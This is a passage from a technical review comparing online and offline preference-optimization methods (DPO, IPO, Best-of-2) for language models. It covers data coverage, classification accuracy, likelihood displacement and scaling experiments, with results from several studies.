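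Contrast between responses did not help on its own, since pairing a response from step 800 with one from step 4,000 gave no improvement over pairing two from step 4,000. Nor did higher quality, because the datasets with the strongest responses did worst. The two more successful datasets both had at least one side close to the SFT model.

Tang and colleagues attribute this to the start of training. If the SFT model wrote part of the data, the first updates are close to on-policy, and the policy can make one solid improvement before it drifts away from the data. The example with three responses suggests a second reason, which is that a pair of A and C, unlike a pair of A and B, teaches the model to avoid what it currently writes. To reach the IPO target on that pair, A would have to go from one-eighteenth as likely as C to about eight times as likely.

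The experiment doesn't completely isolate closeness. Replacing pairs of step-800 and step-4,000 responses with pairs of SFT and step-800 responses brings the data closer to the starting model, but it also lowers their quality and may change the contrast between the two responses in each pair. It would have been useful to test pairs of SFT and step-4,000 responses as well, which combine the starting model's own responses with the best available ones. If it is enough for one response in each pair to be close to the starting model, these pairs should work well.

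The strong result for the original dataset also depends on the setup, because Tang and colleagues had already fine-tuned the policy on the same text for three to four passes. A developer who downloads a preference dataset written by unrelated models would lack this advantage unless they first fine-tuned on its responses, as Rafailov and colleagues had recommended for DPO.

### When quality outweighed closeness

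Later experiments with larger models confirm that closeness often matters, but they do not show that quality is unimportant. *CroCo* (2026) compares training EuroLLM-9B with DPO on pairs it generated itself and on pairs from aya-3B. EuroLLM-9B improved in 10 of 14 settings with its own pairs, while the gains with aya-3B's pairs were at most 1.7 points and often close to zero or slightly negative. The paper attributes this to the origin of the data rather than their quality, but aya-3B is a smaller model and may have written worse responses.

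Pan and colleagues found that response quality had a large effect. They trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model with DPO on the UltraFeedback dataset, using a reward model to sort the responses to each prompt into five tiers. They measured length-adjusted win rates on AlpacaEval 2, a chat benchmark, where the SFT model scored 12.7%. When the losing responses always came from the lowest tier, improving the winning responses raised the score from 25.8% to 36.5%. The score stayed between 33.6% and 36.5% when they varied the losing responses and always took the winning ones from the top tier.

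In another test, they kept the winning responses the same and changed only the difference in quality between the winning and losing responses. This shifted the score by 0.8 to 1.4 points, so the difference mattered little, as Tang and colleagues had also found. Better winning responses helped a great deal, even though they came from other models.

The two studies tested different kinds of quality. Tang and colleagues used pairs in which both responses were strong and came from one policy of the same size as the learner. Pan and colleagues used responses from various models and improved the winning response while the losing one stayed poor, so their policy could improve by imitating the winners. They checked this by fixing the winners and having the current policy write the losers throughout training. The result was 37.6%, compared with 35.8% for ordinary fine-tuning on the winners alone,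 which suggests that most of the improvement came from imitation.

Using data closer to the model still helped. When Pan and colleagues replaced 10% of the data with pairs that included the model's own responses, the score rose from 34.5% to 39.4% when the winning responses were good, and from 25.8% to 27.7% when they were poor. Raising the share to 20% brought no further gain.

The starting model also affects which kind of data works better. Sun, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Is On-Policy Data always the Best Choice*, trained three models with DPO, either on UltraFeedback's responses or on responses that the model itself wrote before training. The same preference model labelled both kinds. The figures are length-adjusted win rates on AlpacaEval 2:

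| Starting model | Before training | After training on dataset responses | After training on own responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 24.59% | 27.73% | 34.04% |
| Zephyr 7B, after supervised fine-tuning | 8.12% | 20.77% | 13.70% |
| Phi-2, 2.7B | 5.81% | 5.97% | 4.21% |

Llama-3, which had already been through extensive post-training, gained three times as much from its own responses as from the dataset, while Zephyr gained more than twice as much from the dataset as from its own responses. Similarly, *InCo-DPO* (2025) reports that a lightly trained Mistral model learned more from pairs written by the much stronger Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct than from its own, while the instruction-tuned Llama-3 and Gemma-2 learned more from their own.

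Once Zephyr had trained on the dataset, its own responses became the more useful training data. A second round on newly generated responses raised its score from 20.77% to 33.28%, while a second round on dataset responses raised it only to 23.77%. Training on its own responses first and the dataset second ended at about 22%. Sun and colleagues conclude that a model first needs diverse outside data and later benefits more from its own samples. This order effect differs from the one in the shuffling test because the model's own responses were not the same in the two sequences. But it suggests why the closeness result may not apply to every model. Training on its own samples can only teach a model to choose among responses it already writes, and a weak model may write few good ones.

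## Why accurate classification did not bring better responses

Tang and colleagues next tested whether classification accuracy explained the performance gap. They found that the proxy preference model was a better classifier than the offline policy, but found little sign that a policy writes better responses when it classifies more accurately. The online policies wrote the best responses but classified the preference dataset no better than guessing.

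### Using a policy as a classifier

A policy does not output preferences, but one can work out a preference from its probabilities. For two responses, compare $s_\theta$, the amount by which training has raised the log-probability of each:

$$f_\theta(x,y_1,y_2) = s_\theta(y_1) - s_\theta(y_2).$$

A positive $f_\theta$ counts as a prediction that $y_1$ is better, and a negative one as a prediction that $y_2$ is. If $y_1$ is the winning response, $f_\theta$ equals $h_\theta$, the quantity inside the DPO, IPO and SLiC losses. So the policy's classification accuracy is the share of pairs on which $h_\theta$ is positive.

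This test measures how training changed the relative probability of the two responses, not which one the policy is more likely to write. Suppose the SFT model is 3,000 times as likely to write the losing response as the winning one, a difference of about 8 in log-probability. If IPO training with $\beta = 0.1$ hits its target, it shifts the difference by 5 toward the winning response, leaving a gap of 3. The policy now classifies the pair correctly, but it is still about 20 times as likely to write the losing response.

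Chen, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings*, used a stricter test called ranking accuracy. It measures how often the policy gives the winner a higher probability than the loser, without comparing either to the reference model. Public preference-trained models, including Llama 2 7B Chat and Zephyr 7B, generally scored below 60% on common datasets. By the time the validation loss reached its minimum in the researchers' own DPO runs, training had corrected fewer than 10% of the pairs that the starting model ranked wrongly. Most of the fall in the loss came from widening the margin on pairs that the model already ranked correctly.

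### Accuracy and response quality came apart

In the performance-gap study, proxy preference models reached about 70–90% accuracy on their training data, depending on the task. Offline policies of the same size reached 60–70% on the preference dataset. Online policies stayed near or slightly below 50% throughout training.

Each policy figure comes from a sample of 256 pairs, which gives a margin of error of about six percentage points. The online result is therefore consistent with guessing, and its slight shortfall needs no explanation.

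Tang and colleagues also tested the models on pairs generated during an online run, which neither the proxy nor the offline policy had seen in training. The proxy was again generally more accurate than either policy, so its advantage cannot be due to memorizing training pairs. The proxy's accuracy fell as the online policy moved away from the original data, which may partly explain why online training eventually over-optimizes. These estimates are rougher because they use only 64 pairs near each of ten checkpoints.

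Later evidence also favours separate reward models as classifiers. *RMGAP* (2026), a benchmark that tests reward models on diverse preferences, includes a Llama-3.1 8B model trained with DPO. It chose the better response in 55.4% of pairs, while two of the strongest dedicated reward models of about the same size scored 68.0% and 70.0%. The DPO model and the reward models were trained on different data, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of using a policy as a classifier.

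To test whether accuracy helps a policy write better responses, Tang and colleagues plotted their checkpoints' win rates against their accuracy on the preference dataset. They found little correlation among the offline checkpoints. Across the online and offline checkpoints combined, higher accuracy goes with lower win rates, but Tang and colleagues warn against concluding that accuracy does harm. Online training is not designed to classify a fixed dataset, so low accuracy on one does not mean it failed at its own task.

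The plot uses only one run of each kind per task, all with default settings. It can show that accuracy and quality diverged during those runs, but not that every method of raising accuracy would fail. This evidence does not fully support Tang and colleagues' prediction that raising accuracy with a new loss function, architecture or model size would be unlikely to help much.

In their study of over-optimization, Rafailov and colleagues also tested whether accuracy correlated with win rate, using three losses and three sizes of Pythia model. DPO and SLiC showed almost no correlation. IPO showed a weak positive one, but only because larger models did better on both measures. Among models of the same size, the correlation disappeared. Training loss predicted win rate no better than accuracy did.

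When Chen and colleagues tracked a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model through DPO training, ranking accuracy and win rate rose together at first. Once the policy had moved far enough from the reference model, accuracy kept rising but the win rate fell, even though held-out loss was still improving. This may explain the weak correlation in the other two studies, because a measure that rises steadily can have little overall correlation with one that rises and then falls. Ranking accuracy may therefore be a less reliable sign of response quality later in offline training.

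### How a poor classifier can write better responses

It may seem impossible for training to improve a policy's responses without teaching it to tell good responses from bad ones. For any measure of quality $q$,

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}[q(y)] = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_{\text{ref}}}\left[\frac{\pi_\theta(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}\,q(y)\right].$$

The policy can improve on the SFT model only if training tends to multiply the probabilities of better responses by larger factors than those of worse ones. A few responses whose probabilities rise enormously can account for the whole improvement, but classification accuracy counts every pair equally.

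Suppose an SFT model writes an excellent response 1% of the time and a mediocre one 99% of the time. Online training reverses these proportions, but the trained policy ranks responses within each group at random. In a dataset of pairs from the SFT model, about 98% of the pairs compare two responses from the same group. The policy ranks half of those pairs correctly, and all of the remaining 2%. Its classification accuracy has therefore hardly changed, at about 51%, even though it now writes an excellent response 99% of the time.

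Conversely, a policy could classify perfectly and still write almost the same responses as before training, if training raised the probability of every better response only very slightly more than that of every worse one.

Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, produced an extreme case with a 1-billion-parameter Pythia model. They trained it on pairs of routes through a graph, in which the preferred route was a Hamiltonian cycle, which visits every point once and returns to the start. Such a route is easy to check but thought to be hard to find in general. As a classifier, the policy was 99.3% accurate on new graphs, slightly better than a separate reward model at 98.0%. But the policy never generated a correct route, even for graphs in its training data.

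They also proved that this can happen in general. A policy can separate correct from incorrect responses by a reward margin $\delta$ while the total probability of a correct response rises by a factor of at most $e^{\delta/\beta}$. If correct responses were extremely rare to begin with, they can stay extremely rare.

Tang and colleagues attribute the online policies' low accuracy to their changing training data. As a policy learns to separate winners from losers in one batch, it writes fewer responses like the losers, so later batches contain different kinds of pairs. A small network may not retain what it learned from the earlier ones. Each change to the policy still shifts probability towards responses that the proxy prefers. But the original dataset compares many responses that the policy now rarely writes, and online training does nothing to keep the policy ranking them correctly. This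 explanation is plausible, but Tang and colleagues did not run an experiment to isolate it.

Fitting the comparisons can even make an offline policy's responses worse. *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (2025) constructs a case with three responses and a policy that has only one adjustable parameter, which is not enough to fit every comparison. DPO and IPO both ranked the responses in the wrong order and lowered the average reward. Both raised the average reward when the dataset contained equal numbers of comparisons for each pair.

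### Policies could not classify their own samples

Tang and colleagues also had policies classify pairs of their own responses, with the golden model's preferences as the correct answers. No policy, including the online ones, did significantly better than chance at any point in training.

In theory, the optimal IPO policy should be a perfect classifier if the golden model ranks all responses consistently. The policy's log-ratio for a response is proportional to that response's win rate, so the better response always has the higher log-ratio. Tang and colleagues conclude that all their policies were probably far from optimal.

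A policy that fails this test can still write well. In the example above, the trained policy writes excellent responses 99% of the time, so nearly all pairs of its own samples consist of two excellent responses. Its accuracy across all pairs of its own samples is again about 51%.

The online IPO loss does not directly train a policy to pass this test either, because its gradient omits the policy's effect on which pairs are sampled next. A policy can therefore learn from every pair it samples and still classify its next samples no better than chance.

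Zhang and Ranganath (2025), in *Preference learning made easy*, make a broader case against judging a policy by its accuracy on fixed data. They argue that a sound evaluation must respect both people's preferences and how often the model writes each response, and they prove that only a form of win rate does both. Accuracy on a fixed dataset ignores how often the model writes each response. A policy can rank two responses in the dataset more correctly, which lowers the DPO loss, while shifting probability to bad responses outside it.

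Online sampling removes this problem, but Zhang and Ranganath show that a lower DPO loss still doesn't guarantee a higher win rate. The loss measures how well the policy's log-ratios predict preferences, not how often its responses win. They recommend choosing checkpoints by win rate instead of validation loss.

### Why winning responses became less likely

Judging by their formula, the direct losses should make winning responses more likely and losing ones less likely. But Tang and colleagues found that the winning responses in the preference dataset became less likely on average in every kind of run, and that the fall was steepest in offline training. The fall is harder to explain for offline policies, which train directly on those responses, than for online policies, which never train on them and may have learned to produce better ones.

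The IPO loss allows this because it depends only on the difference between the two log-ratios. With $\beta = 0.1$, the target is 5:

| Winner's log-ratio | Loser's log-ratio | Difference | IPO loss | Change in the winner's probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 | −2.5 | 5 | 0 | About 12 times more likely |
| −10 | −15 | 5 | 0 | About 22,000 times less likely |
| 3 | 1 | 2 | 9 | About 20 times more likely |

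In the second row, the loser has become about 3.3 million times less likely, so the difference between the winner and the loser is exactly right. The loss is zero even though the policy now almost never writes either response. In the third row, the winner has become much more likely, but the loss is higher because the loser has also become more likely.

In a long response, a fall of 10 in log-probability can come from a small change to each token. Spread evenly over 100 tokens, it makes each one about 10% less likely. The exact wording becomes very rare, but the policy may still write something similar.

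Rafailov and colleagues point out that some decline is to be expected. Developers often fine-tune the SFT model on the winning responses first, so these look like samples from the reference policy. The average log-ratio on samples from the reference is $-\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{ref}}\,\|\,\pi_\theta)$, which is negative whenever the two policies differ. (This KL divergence runs in the opposite direction to the one that Tang and colleagues use as a budget.)

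Tang and colleagues fine-tuned on both the winning and the losing responses, so the same argument applies to the average of the two. The winners' average log-ratio is then approximately

$$\tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}[h_\theta] - \mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{ref}}\,\|\,\pi_\theta).$$

If the average difference between winner and loser is 5, the winners become more likely only while this KL divergence is below 2.5. Above that, they become less likely, even if the policy meets the IPO target on average.

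A policy can produce better responses even as the likelihood of the winning responses in its dataset falls. When Rafailov and colleagues plotted win rates against this fall, the win rates first rose and then dropped, much as they did against the ordinary KL divergence. Tang and colleagues' offline policies also improved before they over-optimized, but less directly than the online policies, because training did not simply move probability onto the better responses in the dataset.

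More recent studies have found the same decline in other settings. *DPO-Shift* (2025) reports that DPO also makes winning responses less likely on held-out test data. *ACPO* (2026) found that in vision-language models, which take images as well as text, the winners' log-ratio rises briefly under DPO and then falls steadily. *Normalized Rewards for Preference Optimization* (2026) attributes a significant part of the decline to a few outlier tokens whose probabilities drop sharply. Adding a regularization term that targets these tokens to DPO kept the winners' likelihood roughly constant, so learning from pairs does not necessarily cause the decline.

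### Where the lost probability goes

If both responses in a pair become less likely, other responses must become more likely. In *Unintentional Unalignment*, Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) use the term "likelihood displacement" for the fall in the preferred response's likelihood. The displacement is benign if the probability moves to responses that are just as good, such as paraphrases of the preferred one, and catastrophic if it moves to much worse ones.

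Training on a single prompt can cause catastrophic likelihood displacement, in which probability shifts from the preferred response to one with the opposite meaning. "Unintentional Unalignment" reports experiments that used DPO to train the small language model OLMo-1B on one prompt, with "No" as the preferred response and "Never" as the rejected one. Averaged over ten prompts, the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to a low of 0.01, while that of "Yes" rose. Experiments with IPO gave similar results.

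In their explanation, the update favours tokens whose final-layer vectors align with the winner's vector minus the loser's. "No" and "Never" have similar meanings, so subtracting their vectors may cancel much of what they share, and the result can point towards an unrelated or opposite word. For longer responses, the researchers developed a similarity score from the model's internal representations. Pairs with high scores caused the largest falls in the winners' likelihood, and training on pairs with low scores made the winners more likely.

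Sampling the pairs from the starting model doesn't prevent the problem. The researchers had Llama-3-8B-Instruct write two responses to each of a set of unsafe prompts, then trained it with DPO to prefer refusals. For more than 70% of the prompts, both responses were already refusals, so most of the training compared one refusal with another. The share of prompts that the model refused fell from 74.4% to 33.4%. Training only on the 5% of pairs with the most distinct responses prevented the fall.

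*Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025) describes another cause, the squeezing effect, which arises when training pushes down a response that the policy already considers unlikely. A calculation for a single token shows how it works. If one treats the model's scores for each token as free parameters, a small step against token $l$ changes the log-probability of any other token $i$ in proportion to

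$$\pi_i + \pi_l - \sum_j \pi_j^2.$$

Suppose the policy gives its most likely token a probability of 70%, a good alternative 20% and a third token almost all of the remaining 10%. The squares of these probabilities sum to 0.54. If the losing token has a probability near zero, the most likely token gains probability ($0.70 - 0.54 = 0.16$) and the good alternative loses probability ($0.20 - 0.54 = -0.34$). If the most likely token is the losing token, the good alternative gains probability ($0.20 + 0.70 - 0.54 = 0.36$).

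Online training samples responses from the policy, so it mostly lowers the probability of responses that the policy is likely to write. Offline training often does this to responses that the policy would seldom write, especially late in a run. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* proposes this difference as a reason on-policy DPO often works better. It tested the idea by adding the losing responses to supervised fine-tuning, which made them more likely before DPO began. Other responses then lost probability more slowly during DPO.

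The harm may be greatest where few responses are acceptable. *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026) notes that several studies found DPO tends to make models worse at mathematics and reasoning. In these tasks, when a correct answer loses probability, there are few other correct answers that can gain it.

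## Tests of a different loss function and larger models

The IPO loss depends only on the difference between the winner and the loser, so offline training can reduce it by making both responses less likely. The loss, rather than the fixed data, might therefore have been limiting offline training. To check, Tang and colleagues repeated their comparison with a loss that ignores the losing response, and then with larger policies. Online training usually still performed better in both tests. But both changes also brought the performance of training on shuffled online data closer to that of online training, so coverage explained more of the gap than in the first experiments.

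### The Best-of-2 loss

The Best-of-2 loss is

$$-\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log \pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)\big],$$

which is ordinary supervised fine-tuning on the winner of each pair. (The formula in the study lacks the minus sign, and minimizing it as printed would teach the policy to avoid the winners.) The loser helps determine which response wins, and the policy then never trains on it. The loss also has no reference model and no $\beta$. In the online version, the policy writes two responses, the proxy preference model picks one, and the policy trains on that one.

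In the earlier example with responses A, B and C, three very different policies all had an IPO loss of zero because the bad response C never appeared in the data. Under Best-of-2, the policy that produces A 98.3% of the time has a loss of 0.02, the one that produces C 90% of the time has a loss of 2.3, and the one that produces C 99.9% of the time has a loss of 6.9. The loss falls only when the policy produces A more often, which leaves less probability for C.

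The drawback, as Tang and colleagues note, is that the policy also imitates the winner when both responses are bad.

### What dropping the loser changes

Dropping the loser matters much more offline than online. If both responses come from a policy $\mu$, the average Best-of-2 update splits into two parts:

$$\sum_y \mu(y)\,\big(2p(y\succ\mu)-1\big)\,\nabla\log\pi(y) \;+\; \sum_y \mu(y)\,\nabla\log\pi(y).$$

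The first part is contrastive: it raises the probability of responses that win more than half their comparisons and lowers the probability of the rest, as a winner-minus-loser update does. The second part imitates all of $\mu$'s responses, good or bad.

When the policy generates its own pairs, $\mu=\pi$ and the second part, the imitation term, is zero because probabilities sum to one. Online Best-of-2 therefore pushes the policy in the same average direction as the preference term in online IPO, without the KL penalty. Its individual updates are noisier because it doesn't subtract the losing response, which would cancel some of the randomness. On a fixed dataset, the imitation term remains and keeps the policy near the data.

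Later work on reinforcement learning supports the idea that this helps with old data. *Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE* (2025) considers a simple algorithm that raises the probability of responses with a reward of 1 and lowers the probability of those with a reward of −1. When another policy wrote the responses, the negative half of the update drives the learner as far from that policy as possible, and without safeguards the model eventually degenerates. IPO's finite target limits this push, but IPO still lowers the probability of responses that the current policy may no longer write.

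Arnal, Narozniak and colleagues, including Tang, studied the range between these two kinds of training in *Asymmetric REINFORCE for off-Policy Reinforcement Learning* (2025). They weighted each response by $r-V$, its reward minus a constant. With rewards of 1 and −1, $V=0$ gives a contrastive update and $V=-1$ gives Best-of-2. They found that on-policy training can safely use both good and bad examples, while off-policy training does better when it emphasizes the good ones. *Anatomy of Off-Policy Policy Gradient* (2026) gives the same explanation for this result as the formula above, which is that lowering the constant adds supervised training towards the policy that generated the data.

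### Results with Best-of-2

Tang and colleagues discuss Best-of-2 results for three tasks. On two of them, online training still outperformed offline training on the original pairs, so the contrastive loss cannot be the only cause of the gap.

However, this loss almost inherently favors online training. With unlimited data, the best offline policy reproduces the distribution of winners, $2\mu(y)\,p(y\succ\mu)$, in which no response is more than twice as likely as in the dataset. (IPO's target, by contrast, was a factor of 148 between winner and loser.) The SFT model's responses were already much like the dataset's, so offline training would end close to where it starts. The formula that Gao and colleagues use for best-of-$n$ sampling, $\log n-(n-1)/n$, gives a KL divergence of only about 0.19 for $n=2$. Even with perfectly consistent preferences, the policy would beat the SFT model no more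 than two-thirds of the time. A real run can overfit its finite dataset and move further, but the loss doesn't ensure that the extra movement is an improvement. In online training, each update starts from an already improved policy, so small gains accumulate.

More surprisingly, under Best-of-2, offline training on shuffled online data matched online training quite well in its trade-off between KL divergence and win rate, at least over the range of KL divergence that the runs reached. Under IPO, it had remained clearly worse than online training on most tasks.

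That qualification matters because two runs can follow the same curve but stop at different points on it. The ideal Best-of-2 policy for shuffled data is an average of the winners from every stage of the online run, so its win rate is the average of theirs. If the online policy improved throughout, the policy trained on shuffled data should end with a lower win rate than the online policy.

This may also explain an apparent conflict with Noukhovitch, Huang and colleagues (2024), who trained Pythia models to summarize Reddit posts in *Asynchronous RLHF*, using samples from slightly earlier versions of the policy. As the samples got older, online DPO kept much more of its performance than Best-of-2, and they suggested that the contrastive loss was the reason. They measured performance after a training run of fixed length, whereas the match in the DeepMind experiment was between trade-off curves.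 Best-of-2 can improve only a limited amount on one batch of samples before it needs new ones, so old samples could slow it down without changing the curve. Noukhovitch and colleagues reported this pattern for PPO but not for Best-of-2.

### The exception on Chat Arena

On Chat Arena, offline Best-of-2 did about as well as online Best-of-2, and slightly better at high KL divergence. Tang and colleagues suggest that supervised training on the winning responses may be enough for this dataset.

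*Preference Fine-Tuning of LLMs Should Leverage Suboptimal, On-Policy Data* (Tajwar, Singh and colleagues, 2024) describes when that might happen. In its experiments, offline supervised training could work well if the reference model was already likely to write the best responses. If those responses were unlikely, policies did better with on-policy samples, a loss that lowers the probability of some responses, or both.

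It isn't clear that Chat Arena fits this description better than the other tasks, because the DeepMind researchers fine-tuned the starting policy on the responses from all four datasets. Another possible explanation is that many of the winning answers came from chatbots much stronger than a 770-million-parameter policy, so imitating them could teach the policy things that rarely appear in its own samples. Pan and colleagues found a similar benefit from good winning responses written by other models. Nobody has tested either explanation on the DeepMind setup.

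### Policies of 3 and 11 billion parameters

For the last of their five explanations, Tang and colleagues returned to IPO and trained policies with 3 billion and 11 billion parameters alongside the original 770 million. The proxy preference model stayed at 770 million, and the golden model and baseline policy were also unchanged. Limited computing power forced them to use smaller batches and fewer steps for the larger policies, and the supervised fine-tuning differed too:

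| | 770M | 3B | 11B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs per step in preference training | 32 | 16 | 8 |
| Supervised fine-tuning, passes over the data | 3–4 | About 1 | About half |

Peak win rates generally rose with policy size. The 3-billion-parameter policies peaked at a similar KL divergence to the smaller ones, but the KL figures are not strictly comparable because each size has its own SFT model. The KL figures are also noisier at 3 billion parameters because the researchers used 32 prompts for each estimate instead of 256.

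To compare the methods across policy sizes, the researchers pooled the results for each method at each size and took the 90% quantile, the win rate that only the top tenth of results exceed. They divided this by the online figure for the same size, so online training always scores 1. On two of three tasks, the score for shuffled online data rose markedly towards 1 as the policy grew, while the score for ordinary offline training rose much more slowly. Chat Arena showed no clear pattern.

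A quantile is less sensitive to a single lucky measurement than a maximum. But it depends on the whole pool, and the offline pool came from a sweep over many settings. If most of those settings were poor, the 90% quantile could fall well below what a developer would get from the best setting.

Dividing by the online result can also hide changes in the absolute gap. Suppose online and offline policies win 40% and 30% of comparisons at one model size, and 60% and 48% at a larger size. The normalized offline score rises from 0.75 to 0.80, but the gap grows from 10 to 12 percentage points. The study plots absolute win rates in an appendix, but its discussion relies on the normalized ones.

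### Why the gap might shrink

Some of the narrowing could come from a limit on online training. Gao and colleagues had found that a 6-billion-parameter policy gained less than a 1.2-billion-parameter one from the same reward model. In *Does RLHF Scale?*, Hou, Du and colleagues (2024) tested policies of 9 to 200 billion parameters and also found that larger ones gained less from reinforcement learning with a fixed reward model. If the small proxy limits the gains of a large online policy, the normalized gap can shrink without offline training becoming more effective.

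The fixed proxy also made the test harder for online training. The 11-billion-parameter online policy was about 14 times the size of the proxy model supplying its feedback, while the offline policy still learned from the golden model's labels. Online training nevertheless performed better. Tang and colleagues expected a larger proxy to raise the online peak and widen the gap again, but did not test this. Their experiment therefore provides little evidence about what happens when a developer enlarges the reward model along with the policy.

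Separate experiments by Rafailov and colleagues suggest that offline training improves with model size. A 1-billion-parameter model moved much further from its starting point than larger models did under the same settings, and it began to over-optimize almost immediately. Smaller models also relied more on response length, a simple feature that often correlates with human preference. But the experiments included no online comparison, so they can't show how much of the gap between online and offline training this improvement would close.

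Training on data from earlier policies also seems to harm larger policies less. Noukhovitch and colleagues kept a 410-million-parameter reward model and increased the policy from 410 million to 2.8 billion parameters. At the largest size, even the run with the oldest samples finished close to the best one. Enlarging the reward model instead did not have this effect. The result for larger policies is consistent with the better results from shuffled data at DeepMind, but all of these runs kept generating new samples, so they don't show that a large policy could do as well on a fixed dataset.

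The shorter training runs are a bigger problem for the DeepMind result. With fewer steps, a complete shuffle moves the average pair fewer updates from its original place, and a little shuffling had done no harm in the earlier test. So shuffled data may have worked better for the large policies partly because shuffling changed the order less. The difference in fine-tuning, by contrast, could have made ordinary offline training look worse than it otherwise would have. The 11-billion-parameter policy had seen only about half of the fine-tuning data, so the preference pairs may have been less like its own outputs.

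### Whether scale could close it

Tang and colleagues conclude that enlarging the policy alone is unlikely to close the gap between online and offline alignment. In their setup, 11 billion parameters weren't enough. They tested only three sizes, which is too few to tell whether the gap would slowly close or level off in larger models, and they also say it is unclear whether the gap will plateau.

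The DeepMind models are also small by current standards. *LlamaRL* (2025) describes reinforcement learning on a model with 405 billion parameters, about 37 times as many as the largest DeepMind policy. It also reports that training 8 and 70 billion parameter models on samples from a slightly older policy was sometimes unstable unless the developers corrected for the difference between that policy and the current one. Larger models can evidently still be affected by where their data come from.

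Rankings of training methods can change abruptly with scale, so results from small models may not hold for larger ones. Li (2026), in *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?*, trained Qwen 2.5 models on grade-school mathematics problems. SimPO, a variant of DPO with no reference model, was the worst of the offline methods at 0.5, 1.5 and 3 billion parameters and the best at 7 billion, with 85.8% of answers correct.

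Li ran online reinforcement learning only at the two smallest model sizes. It was 1.5 percentage points behind offline DPO at the smaller size and 8.9 points ahead at the larger. Two sizes are too few to establish a trend, and mathematics with checkable answers is a different task from learning preferences. But the change was in the opposite direction to DeepMind's, which is another reason not to assume that the gap steadily shrinks as models grow.

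### What this means for coverage

Both tests make it harder to conclude from the first shuffling experiment that coverage doesn't matter. Under Best-of-2, replacing the original pairs with shuffled online data removed most of the visible gap on the tasks that had one, even though the new labels came from the weaker proxy, so the content of the data made a large difference. With larger policies, the order of the data seemed to matter less under IPO too, though this result is subject to the doubt about shorter runs.

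Coverage may not be what helped under Best-of-2, though. Shuffled online data contain a wider range of responses than the original dataset, but they also contain better ones, and a policy that imitates better responses will usually improve. Training with Best-of-2 on pairs generated entirely by the final online policy could separate the two explanations. The responses in these pairs are good but lack variety, and training on them with IPO had failed almost completely. Under Best-of-2, the ideal result would be a policy at least as good as the one that generated them. Tang and colleagues reported results on this dataset only for IPO, so it is unclear whether Best-of-2 needed the breadth of the shuffled data or just its best responses.

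## Theories that tie the gap to coverage

In the shuffling test, offline training on an online run's own responses usually performed worse than the run itself, so Tang and colleagues concluded that coverage alone could not explain the gap. Later in 2024, other researchers attributed the same gap to coverage. The two groups use "coverage" in different senses, so their positions conflict less than they seem to.

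### Two meanings of coverage

Tang and colleagues used "coverage" to mean the variety of responses in a dataset, regardless of which responses the model being trained is likely to write.

Theorists instead compare two distributions. If $\mu$ is the policy that wrote the data and $\pi$ is a policy that training might produce, the coverage coefficient is

$$C_\pi = \max_{x,y}\;\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\mu(y\mid x)}.$$

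Low values mean good coverage. If $\pi$ gives a response a probability of 50% and $\mu$ gives it 1%, the coefficient is at least 50, and a thousand responses from $\mu$ include that response only about ten times. If $\mu$ never generates the response, the coefficient is infinite. Some theorists use an average of the ratio instead of its maximum.

The ratio limits how much errors can grow. If a learner's reward estimates have an average squared error of $\varepsilon$ on responses from $\mu$, their average squared error on responses from $\pi$ is at most $C_\pi\,\varepsilon$. A very diverse dataset doesn't guarantee a low ratio, because it can still contain few examples of the responses the policy ends up generating. Even a narrow dataset perfectly covers the policy that generated it.

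Shuffling changes how well each batch matches the policy training on it, but does not change either kind of coverage for the dataset as a whole.

### Bad policies that DPO permits

*Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?* (April 2024) gives a simple case in which poor coverage lets DPO go wrong. A prompt has three possible responses. The reference policy writes the first two half the time each and never writes the third, and the dataset contains one comparison, in which the first beats the second. If the policy gives these two responses probabilities $a$ and $b$, the DPO loss is

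$$\log\big(1+(b/a)^{\beta}\big),$$

which is lowest when $b=0$, whatever the value of $a$. A policy that writes the first response 10% of the time and the third 90% of the time therefore minimizes the loss. PPO would never settle on that policy, because its KL penalty is infinite for a response that the reference never writes. The general theorem is that every policy an ideal PPO run can reach also minimizes the DPO loss, but DPO has further solutions that PPO rules out.

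A 2026 review of the mathematics of alignment, *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback*, repeats the argument and concludes that developers should not use DPO when the data cover the possible answers poorly. But the example shows only that the loss permits a bad policy, not that training will produce one. It also requires a preference so one-sided that only an infinite reward difference fits it, and a reference probability of exactly zero, which no language model assigns.

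The paper's experiments are better evidence of a practical problem. They used Llama 2 7B, trained on SafeRLHF, a dataset with separate labels for safety and helpfulness. In the iterative version of DPO, the model wrote new responses in each round and a learned reward model labelled them.

| Training | Safe responses | Helpfulness score |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 41.6% | −2.62 |
| DPO | 55.4% | −4.19 |
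| DPO, after fine-tuning on the dataset's safe responses | 71.8% | −1.62 |
| Iterative DPO, round 1 | 86.7% | −3.22 |
| Iterative DPO, round 4 | 99.9% | −2.96 |
| PPO | 99.5% | 1.69 |

Bringing the model closer to the data helped DPO. Iterative DPO, which brings the data closer to the model by using fresh samples from it, made the model almost perfectly safe but left it much less helpful than PPO did. On competitive programming problems, where test cases supply nearly perfect labels, iterative DPO made the model worse. A 34-billion-parameter Code Llama solved 15.2% of the CodeContests test problems after supervised fine-tuning, 3.2% after iterative DPO and none after offline DPO, while PPO raised the figure to 22.4%. Fresh samples with accurate labels were evidently not enough to make DPO work on these problems.

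### Global and local coverage

In *The Importance of Online Data*, Song, Swamy and colleagues (2024) strengthened the theoretical case by assuming that true rewards are finite and that DPO's implicit rewards are accurate, on average, for responses from the reference policy, which also generates the dataset in their setting.

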